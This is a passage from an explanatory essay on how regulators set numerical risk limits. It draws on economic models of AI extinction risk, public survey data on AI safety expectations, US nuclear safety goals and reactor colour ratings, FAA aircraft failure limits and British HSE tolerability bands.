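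At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should stop when *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10. *v* rises as people grow richer because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. How soon it reaches 10 depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction.

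Jones's second model is closer to an acceptance threshold, because society takes the extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. It should go ahead if the risk is below the cutoff

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

If γ = 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today, and it can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones assumes that the future loses 2 percent of its weight each year, half from mortality and half from discounting (net of births), and that consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI. Total welfare without AI is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

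| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows Jones's cutoffs if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When γ is 2 or 3, this medical benefit matters far more than the economic one, because extra years of life count in full while extra consumption counts for less and less.

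Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Two people who care equally about their descendants could therefore choose limits about 30 times apart if they disagree about whether AI will halve mortality.

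Jones says his purpose is to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and the table supports that point better than it supports any single limit. He also points out that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. The calculation therefore counts individual risk and ignores societal risk. Many people think extinction is worse, and giving it extra weight would lower the cutoffs.

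A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* takes this complaint further, arguing that the paper leaves out both digital people and the enormous future that extinction would prevent. The criticism is only partly fair. Jones does test a lower discount rate, but his population consists of humans who are born and die at ordinary rates.

He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 its author reported a programming error in the original results and published new code. Under the new code, some pause is the best choice in certain cases.

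### At least as good as the existing system

European railway engineers have a rule for setting acceptable risk without putting a price on lives. The rule, which French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Designers can therefore accept slightly riskier doors if better brakes make up for them. The rule needs only the old system's accident record, which becomes the limit for the new one.

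The record also needs an exposure base, such as per descent or per year. Suppose the town replaces its bus with a tram that has half the risk of a fatal failure per descent but runs three times as often. The town should then expect 50 percent more fatal failures a year, even though each ride is safer. The council could claim that the tram satisfies the rule by counting risk per descent, and its opponents could claim that it doesn't by counting risk per year, both with correct arithmetic.

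The rule also holds a new system to the old one's level of safety, however good or bad that was. If the old bus was very dangerous, a new one that is only slightly safer will pass. If the old bus was exceptionally safe, the rule may reject a new one whose benefits would justify slightly more risk. The rule does prevent risk from rising gradually over a series of replacements, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

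For AI, the obvious existing system to compare against is often a person. A developer might say that software for reading X-rays is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than the average radiologist. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a limit for safety-critical uses, because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. A hospital knows roughly what a tired radiologist will miss and can arrange a second reading, but the same number of unfamiliar errors may be harder to catch. Their objection seems strongest where an error can kill people before anybody notices it, and weaker where someone already checks the output.

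A general-purpose model has no single human or mechanical predecessor. A developer can compare it with a radiologist on one task and a programmer on another, but there is no historical record of the risk that one system helps thousands of strangers attack computer networks.

### What Australians said they would accept from AI

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues asked the public about AI risk in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

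The survey improved on simply asking how much risk is acceptable by specifying what people would give up with some of their answers. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

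Jones's second model, with γ = 2, can be used to judge how cautious these answers are by comparing adopting AI now at a 5 percent extinction risk with waiting ten years for a 0.5 percent risk. If AI brings only faster growth, waiting gives more welfare (335 versus 325), which supports the 80 percent. If AI also halves mortality, adopting it now gives slightly more (435 versus 430), because people who die during the wait miss the longer lives.

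Refusing a 1 percent risk is further from the model's result. If life expectancy rises from 100 to 120 years with no extra growth, the cutoff is about 9 percent and hardly changes with risk aversion. Solving climate change would presumably raise it further.

Those who refused may think that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which Jones's calculation rules out. They may also have doubted the offer, since only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. Some may have taken 1 percent to mean "a real chance" and would have given the same answer at 0.1 percent. These three explanations would lead a regulator to different limits, but a regulator couldn't tell from the percentages alone which of them apply.

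### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel contrasts the public's wish for AI to be as safe as flying with forecasts that it is at least 4,000 times riskier. He puts the risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight, with about 150 aviation deaths a year, and cites forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying aviation's annual deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000, which is about the number who would die if five Dreamliners crashed every day, the comparison he uses.

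The forecasts closely match those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters with strong records gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including about a 0.4 percent chance that it would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the chance of extinction contributes 32 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.6 percent, counted as 800 million deaths, adds about 13 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 600,000 a year. AI specialists in the tournament gave higher forecasts, 12 percent and 3 percent, which produce a ratio of about 28,000 by the same method, close to the 30,000 that Noetel also reports. This calculation is a reconstruction, but it reproduces both of his ratios.

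If that is right, the ratio of 4,000 compares two figures in the same unit, deaths per year worldwide. But the aviation standard that Noetel cites alongside it is a risk per flight, and the ratio changes if the comparison is based on passengers. An expected 600,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people is a yearly risk of about one in 13,000 for each person.

| Comparison | Flying | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
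| Expected deaths worldwide in a year | 150 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| One person's yearly risk from AI and risk from one flight | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 13,000 | About 2,250 |
| One person's yearly risk from AI and risk from ten flights | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 13,000 | About 225 |

On every line, AI is far riskier than flying if the forecasts are sound. That is a bigger uncertainty than the exposure base. The aviation figure comes from counting deaths, while the AI figure is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no catastrophe. Five crashes a day would be a steady, visible loss, and regulators would ground the fleet within days. The forecasters expect a small chance of losing hundreds of millions of people or everyone, and about a 98 percent chance that nothing on that scale happens. The image of daily crashes also puts the danger in the present, although the forecasts run to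 the end of the century.

A different definition of catastrophe would change the multiple again. In June 2026 Noetel told UQ News (2026) that experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years if nobody acted to reduce the risk. A catastrophe here could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year, or about 130 times aviation's. If the losses were purely financial, there would be no deaths to compare with aviation's.

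The survey's aviation standard can also be converted into a limit on extinction risk. An expected 150 deaths a year among 8 billion people corresponds to a yearly chance of extinction of about one in 53 million. That is roughly twice the upper end of Stuart Russell's range, if his figures are yearly. Few of the 94 percent are likely to have had this number in mind. Most probably meant that they want AI to be very safe, and aeroplanes are a familiar example of something very safe.

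### Accepting options or accepting levels

Many of the same people who wanted aviation-level safety also supported a delay that would leave a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe means extinction and the period runs to 2100, that risk is about 3,500 times the aviation standard. The answers are consistent, because someone can prefer 0.5 percent to 5 percent without being content with either. They show how much an answer depends on the alternatives in the question.

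In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and four colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with its own risk, cost and benefits, rather than accepting a risk level in isolation. If a manufacturer offers the town a bus with ten times safer brakes at the same price, the old bus's risk is no longer acceptable, even though the bus has not changed. The town council might reasonably tolerate a much higher risk if the bus were the only way to reach a hospital. On this view, even a good survey or statistical analysis cannot find a single acceptable number, because the number changes with the options and with the facts and values that people bring to them.

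The argument is persuasive as a description of how people choose. It also explains why Starr's method, surveys and cost-benefit analysis give such different results, since each offers people different alternatives. It is harder for a regulator to follow as advice. A regulator who judged every case afresh might approve one company's plant but reject another's with the same risk because the second company had a cheaper alternative nearby. Designers also need a target before they know every option. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which an engineer can apply from the start of a project.

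Fixed levels also protect against manipulation of the options being compared. Whoever lists the options can make almost any risk look acceptable by comparing it only with something worse. Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers and their allies of doing a version of this by justifying weaker safety standards for military AI on the grounds that fast adoption is necessary to stay ahead of China. People can still make that argument when a limit is set in advance, but they have to ask openly for an exception.

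A regulator can combine the two approaches by fixing a ceiling that no option may exceed and comparing the options below it. British safety regulators do this by requiring companies to reduce risks that are already below the ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable. The ceiling gives designers a consistent limit, and the comparison identifies better options, such as the cheaper, safer bus. The regulator must still choose a number for the ceiling, and Fischhoff's argument is a good reason to revisit that number when better alternatives appear.

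## Nuclear power: from a safety goal to colours on a public website

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, set a number for the level of harm it would tolerate in 1986 and has kept it since. It has also developed all the steps that link this number to published results. Anyone living near a reactor can look up its colour ratings on the NRC's website. Some of these ratings can be traced back to a yearly chance of death with a few multiplications.

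### A tenth of one percent

Until the 1970s, regulators had no method for calculating how safe a reactor was. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required enough barriers to protect the public. In 1975, a federal study introduced a way to estimate the likelihood of accidents as well as their severity. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the seven years of drafting that followed.

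The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards produced the first draft in 1980. It proposed pairs of numbers, each with an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal to aim for, similar to Britain's tolerability limits. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent, 1,000 deaths in a single accident count as about 4,000, while 1,000 single-death accidents count as 1,000.

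The final policy has neither feature. It sets two goals in words: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It also sets two numerical limits to support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes.

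Many in the industry had asked for 1 percent. The commissioners thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but said a higher figure would not necessarily be a significant risk. So the number is a judgement about what would reassure the neighbours rather than a boundary between safe and dangerous. The commissioners were also uneasy about appearing to permit deaths. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) quotes their insistence that no death from a nuclear plant would ever be "acceptable" in the sense of routine.

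The goals are also weaker than a full acceptance threshold, because exceeding them does not by itself oblige anyone to act. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, and a plant keeps its licence by complying with those regulations.

### From deaths to damaged fuel

The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) converts these percentages into engineering limits. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1 percent of that gives a limit of 5 in 10 million, or half a micromort. The yearly chance of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000, which gives a limit of 2 in a million. The bus commuter's yearly risk of one in 100,000 is 20 times the accident limit and five times the cancer limit.

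As the advisory committee pointed out in 1985, both limits measure individual risk, although the second refers to a population. Suppose two plants run exactly at the cancer limit, one with 1,000 people living within ten miles and the other with a million. On average, the first would cause one cancer death among its neighbours every 500 years and the second would cause two every year, yet both meet the goal. The policy's commitment on risk to society has no separate numerical limit.

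To calculate whether a plant meets the two limits, analysts have to trace an accident from the first broken part to the radiation dose each neighbour receives, and the results become less certain at every step. The NRC therefore uses the expected frequencies of two earlier events as surrogate indicators. Core-damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Large early release frequency includes only those accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material before the neighbours have evacuated.

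To link these events to deaths, the analysts needed the chance that each would kill a person nearby. They took it from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and assumed a large hole in the containment, the building meant to keep radioactive material in. A large early release gave someone within a mile a 3 in 100 chance of prompt death, and core damage gave someone within ten miles a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

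| Step | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Safety goal (0.1 percent of that) | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |
| Surrogate indicator | Large early release | Core damage |
| Indicator threshold, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of death if the event happens | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

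The last row is the product of the two rows above it, so a plant that meets both indicator thresholds also meets both goals, with a margin of about a factor of two for prompt deaths and five for cancer.

Dividing each goal by the chance of death gives the loosest thresholds that would still meet the goals, which are about 1 in 60,000 for a large early release and 1 in 2,000 for core damage. The actual core-damage threshold is much stricter because it predates this calculation. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1980, when it doubted that engineers could confidently demonstrate a much lower figure. The calculation shows that the threshold is strict enough, but doesn't explain why the NRC chose it. NRC staff came closer to deriving the release threshold, which they worked out in the 1990s from the goal for prompt deaths.

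The 1986 policy had suggested an earlier surrogate, keeping the chance of a "large release" below one in a million per reactor-year, but had not defined "large". NRC staff tried for several years to define it and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, so the commissioners let them stop. Meanwhile, the advisory committee had drawn up requirements for a good surrogate, which should be consistent with the goal above it, simpler to use, not so strict that it becomes a new policy, and expressed in terms the public can understand.

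How likely core damage is to cause deaths also depends on the type of reactor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, notes that the NRC's calculation assumes a plant producing 2,441 megawatts of heat. A 5-megawatt microreactor would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so damage to its core should be much less dangerous. Applying the same threshold to both would require the small reactor to be far safer than the health goals require.

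### Estimating accidents that have not happened

If all of the roughly 95 American reactors ran exactly at the core-damage threshold, the country would have about one core-damage accident a century on average. As with the town's bus, accidents are too rare to show whether a particular plant meets the threshold, so engineers have to rely on a model.

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the ways an accident could start, then work out which safety systems would have to fail for each one to damage the core. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If both fail, the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power before the batteries run out. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 2 million.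 Engineers add up the chances for all such routes to get the core-damage frequency.

A real plant has many more routes. The NRC's feasibility study worked through an example based on an operating reactor, in which 13 kinds of initial failure led to 1,536 possible sequences of events. More than half began with a loss of outside electricity. The analysts set most of the sequences aside as too improbable, and only 110 had an estimated frequency of at least one in 100 million a year. Some of those ended with no damage to the core.

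These estimates are uncertain, sometimes enough to affect whether a plant meets the threshold. In one sequence from the example, the plant loses essential cooling water and the seals on its coolant pumps then fail. Its mean estimated frequency was about 1 in 40,000 a year, well below the threshold for the whole plant. But the analysts gave a 5 percent chance that the true figure was above about 1 in 8,300, which would put this sequence alone over the threshold. NRC policy is to compare the mean with the safety goals and also examine the range around it.

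### Grading a plant green, white, yellow or red

The NRC used to rate plants 1, 2 or 3. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a critical history by an American advocacy group, dates the end of that system to March 1996, when *Time* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut on its cover. NRC staff first proposed three colours for the replacement system, the Reactor Oversight Process, and later settled on four. The NRC tried the new system at 13 reactors on nine sites in 1999 and extended it nationwide in 2000.

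The system divides safety into three areas: the reactor, radiation and security. Each area has more specific aims, called "cornerstones", such as preventing the failures that start accidents. The NRC gives colours to performance indicators, which are figures that the companies report every quarter, and to inspection findings, which are faults that its inspectors attribute to a company's poor performance.

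Unplanned shutdowns are a typical performance indicator. The NRC counts them per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is roughly a year of running. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. A reactor that shut down unexpectedly four times in 8,000 hours would score 3.5, which is white.

The threshold between green and white came mainly from the industry's past performance, so white means a plant is doing worse than most. The yellow and red thresholds for shutdowns came from risk models and correspond to increases in core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, respectively. The NRC left out the yellow or red threshold for some indicators because it could not tie them directly to risk data. For example, the indicator for unplanned changes in power can turn white but not yellow or red.

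For inspection findings about the reactor, the green-white line also rests on a calculated risk. The descriptions in the table are the NRC's own.

| Colour | Safety significance of a finding | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 in a million | Company fixes the fault; routine inspections continue |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
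| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Wider inspection, including whether similar faults exist elsewhere |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Inspection of the whole plant and possible orders to the company |

If a fault makes a large early release more likely, the thresholds are ten times lower. Inspectors use decision charts, rather than core-damage calculations, to grade findings about radiation protection, emergency planning and security. A yellow for poor emergency planning therefore does not represent the same calculated risk as a yellow for a broken pump.

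Suppose an emergency pump is broken for 73 days before anyone notices. During that time, the core-damage frequency rises from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000 a year. The increase of 6 in 100,000 a year lasts a fifth of a year, so the finding counts as 1.2 in 100,000 and is rated yellow. If the company had discovered the fault in half the time, the finding would have been white.

The NRC then combines the colours in a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with nothing worse than green gets only the standard inspections. One or two whites normally bring an extra inspection, and three in the same cornerstone have the same effect as a yellow. A red or several yellows lead to an inspection of the whole plant. In the worst category, which the NRC calls unacceptable performance, the plant is not allowed to operate. This part of the system most resembles the town's rule about brake pads, because the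 NRC sets the responses before anyone knows the reading.

The NRC updates the results every quarter. It also sends each plant an annual assessment letter, publishes the letter and then discusses the results at a public meeting. A resident can therefore find the colour, the inspection report behind it and the response.

### What the models leave out

In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that the plant studies depended on unrealistic assumptions. It objected that they left out the pools where plants store used fuel, and it cited faults in design, construction and installation that companies had reported to the NRC. A study that assumes a plant was built as designed may miss accidents that such faults could cause.

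In the earlier example, multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 assumes that the two generators fail independently, but a batch of bad fuel could stop both. If that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the accident becomes about 11 times more likely, or roughly one in 180,000 a year instead of one in 2 million. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC acknowledged that engineers had recognised such shared failures less well in 1975 and had since learned of others from experience, including the failure of coolant-pump seals. It added that they had also learned new ways for a crew to recover during an accident, so better knowledge does not always increase the estimate.

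The NRC excluded sabotage from the safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The chances of death taken from the Surry study cover accidents that start with equipment failures and similar events, but not those that start with earthquakes, which could also block evacuation roads.

The goals also count only deaths, which may be their most serious gap. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed no member of the public in the days and weeks that followed, so the accident would barely count under the NRC's measure of prompt deaths. NRC staff told the commissioners in 1997 that contaminated land could be a major social consequence, and in 2012 they offered the option of developing a policy on property damage. The commissioners chose instead to update the cost-benefit guidance, and said that economic harm should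 not have the same regulatory status as public health and safety.

The NRC deals with uncertainty in its models mainly by also requiring several independent barriers and generous safety margins, to protect against accidents the models omit. It calls this approach defence in depth. In 1990 the commissioners ruled that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The advisory committee accepted most of the criticisms but argued that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the numbers than without them.

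That answer works well for the safety goals but less well for the colours, where a calculated number can determine how closely the NRC examines a plant. The colour calculation compares two runs of the same model, with and without the fault, so errors in unrelated parts of the model largely cancel out, but errors in the relevant part remain. The broken pump exceeded the threshold for yellow by only 20 percent, while the cooling-water sequence in the NRC's example was uncertain by a factor of about five.

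### Plants that are nearly always green

In most quarters, nearly every performance indicator at nearly every American plant is green. This could mean that the plants are well run, that the thresholds are too loose or that companies have learned to manage the figures, and readers cannot tell which from the colours alone.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a full set of green indicators while its reactor vessel was badly corroded. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The indicators did not reflect the damage because none of them measured corrosion of the lid. The NRC later graded the problem red.

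NRC staff combine the indicators with inspection findings rather than treating green as proof of safety, and inspectors continue to visit plants whose indicators are all green. Using two sources of evidence is sensible, though at Davis-Besse the inspectors missed the corrosion too. Such indicators work best for common problems that a company can count. Counting shutdowns may also give operators a reason to hesitate when they should shut the reactor down.

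The wide green band also has a drawback for the public. A resident who sees green at both an excellent plant and a mediocre one cannot tell them apart, so the band fails the standard that Freeman and colleagues applied to health risks. A finer scale would separate the two plants, but it would also rank plants by differences that may be smaller than the models' errors.

### What a resident can learn from a colour

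The watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert mocked the system as a "nuclear crayon". Its *Confusing Report Card* describes two problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC rated a faulty valve in a water system green, and gave a preliminary white to an electrical fault that automatically shut down the reactor. The group correctly explains that the colour gets worse as fewer steps remain before core damage. Its complaint doesn't show how well residents in general understand the colours, which would take an experiment like the ones Budescu and colleagues ran on probability words.

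The colours may still confuse people. Green, yellow and red are familiar from traffic lights, but white has no obvious place between green and yellow. The colours also don't show residents how much danger they personally face. A finding at the bottom of the red band raises the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000. Multiplied by the 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, that adds 4 in 10 million to a neighbour's yearly risk, about one twenty-fifth of the bus commuter's risk. A resident might reasonably take red to mean a much larger risk than that.

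Red is still a reasonable warning, because core damage would affect a great many people at once and the plant has lost much of its protection against it. But the colour describes a loss of safety margin, whereas the international scale for nuclear accidents rates events by severity. The NRC could reduce the confusion by printing the calculated increase beside each colour and briefly explaining what it means for someone living nearby.

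The descriptions of the colours have also been disputed. In 2019, according to Power Magazine, NRC staff proposed changing the description of white from "low to moderate" to "low", and of yellow from "substantial" to "moderate". The industry had also asked the NRC to stop issuing press releases about white findings. The new wording would have made both colours sound milder without changing the level of risk each represented. The NRC still uses the old wording in its explanation of the colours.

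### A fixed goal and changing rules

Newer reactor designs have estimated risks at least ten times lower than those of operating plants. If acceptable risk depends on the available options, as Fischhoff argues, this is a reason to tighten the threshold. Reactor designers adopted a stricter core-damage target of 1 in 100,000 a year, which the NRC's commissioners praised in 1990 but refused to make a requirement. In 2001, the commissioners also rejected a proposal by NRC staff to add the two surrogate indicators to the safety policy. According to a history the NRC published in August 2025, the policy has not changed since 1986.

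The commissioners have also resisted making the health goals binding. NRC staff wanted to include them in Part 53, new rules covering any type of reactor. In March 2024 the commissioners rejected this, partly because a single compulsory measure might be too inflexible for new technologies. The rules the NRC proposed that October instead required applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" with targets acceptable to the NRC. Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports the flexible approach, complained that the proposal gave little guidance on how to choose the metrics or the targets. Flexible measures may suit a microreactor better, but the public will find it harder to compare reactors if each company uses its own.

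In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. He told it to make the Reactor Oversight Process less burdensome and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation cause some cancers. Revising that assumption could affect the core-damage threshold, because the 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer depends on how harmful small doses are. If the NRC decided that they were harmless, that chance would fall, and the same 0.1 percent goal would allow more frequent core damage even though reactors were no safer than before.

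## Numerical risk limits in aviation, industrial safety and flood protection

American nuclear regulators worked from a tolerated chance of death to a limit on fuel damage. Aviation regulators instead started with the existing rate of aircraft crashes and divided it until they had a figure for the designers of a single system.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators assessed the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10 percent of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

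To check an aircraft against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every possible catastrophic failure and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic "failure conditions" and gave each an equal share. A failure condition is an outcome, such as losing all control of the tail, whatever combination of faults leads to it. The limit for each one is

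1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Two of these inputs were rough estimates and the third was a convenient assumption. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because the safety of aircraft in service has remained acceptable. That record now justifies the figure better than the original calculation does.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 conditions at the limit would have a catastrophic system failure once in 10 million hours on average, and accidents with other causes would add to that rate. Less severe failures have looser limits.

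| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 6 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet. This fits the binding American rule, which sets no number but requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects them in the entire life of all aircraft of that type.

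As with the bus and the reactors, nobody can confirm that the design meets the limit by counting accidents. If the condition were ten times as likely as the limit allows, there would still be about a 55 percent chance that it never occurred during the fleet's life. But a single failure early in that life is strong evidence that the design doesn't meet the limit. The FAA therefore won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

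Engineers therefore use the limit while designing. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, so a second pump is enough to meet the limit. The same assumption of independence caused trouble with the diesel generators at the nuclear plant. The FAA asks engineers to look for causes that could make both pumps fail, such as a burst tyre or a maintenance error. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it rarely accepts a low calculated probability as grounds for an exception.

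For some equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests rather than a probability. It does this for emergency lighting because evacuations differ so much that it could not define suitable scenarios for testing the lighting against a numerical limit. For complex systems that rely on software, regulators and manufacturers also check how developers specified, built and tested the system.

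### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets a maximum level of risk and requires companies to reduce their risk below it. HSE first published this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which contains the public limit below. The consultancy Risktec lists the same limit and the other two figures, which it says are now generally accepted internationally for hazardous industries.

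| Band | Worker's yearly chance of death | Public's yearly chance of death | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the controls and watch for changes |

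According to Risktec, HSE chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous occupations, such as mining, demolition and deep-sea fishing. This is Starr's method of inferring what risk people tolerate from accident statistics, and it has the same weakness. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on the public "in the wider interest of society".

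HSE concedes that these limits "rarely bite", because most British industries are much safer than the limits require. The principle of reasonable practicability therefore matters more in practice than the limits. Under this principle, a company must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The commuter on the town bus, with her yearly risk of one in 100,000, is in the tolerable band. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the council would replace the bus only if this cost less than $100,000 a year. Under the British principle, it would probably have to replace the bus even if this cost $150,000 a year, and could refuse only if the cost was far out of proportion to the benefit. It is unclear how far out of proportion the cost must be, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what the principle requires.

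Inspectors usually begin with established good practice, and turn to a new risk calculation when good practice is missing or inadequate. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the company must fit one even if a worker uses the machine for only a few minutes a week. This makes it harder for a company to avoid a precaution by producing a low risk estimate.

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it in return for some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. The people exposed to the risk need not all agree to it. Outright bans are rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from solid to vapour, so employers cannot reliably keep workers from inhaling it. HSE also applies the ceiling flexibly. For example, rescue crews may exceed it briefly to save lives.

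None of these numbers is a legal limit. The law imposes a duty to reduce risk, and the bands help HSE decide what that duty requires. HSE's web page for *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes it as an approach for inspectors and says HSE would not expect the average employer to read it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies nevertheless use it widely, and, as the title indicates, they are critical of the results.

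### Accidents that kill many people at once

Like the NRC's cancer limit, the British limits on individual risk don't restrict how many people are exposed. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims. It considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion on a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

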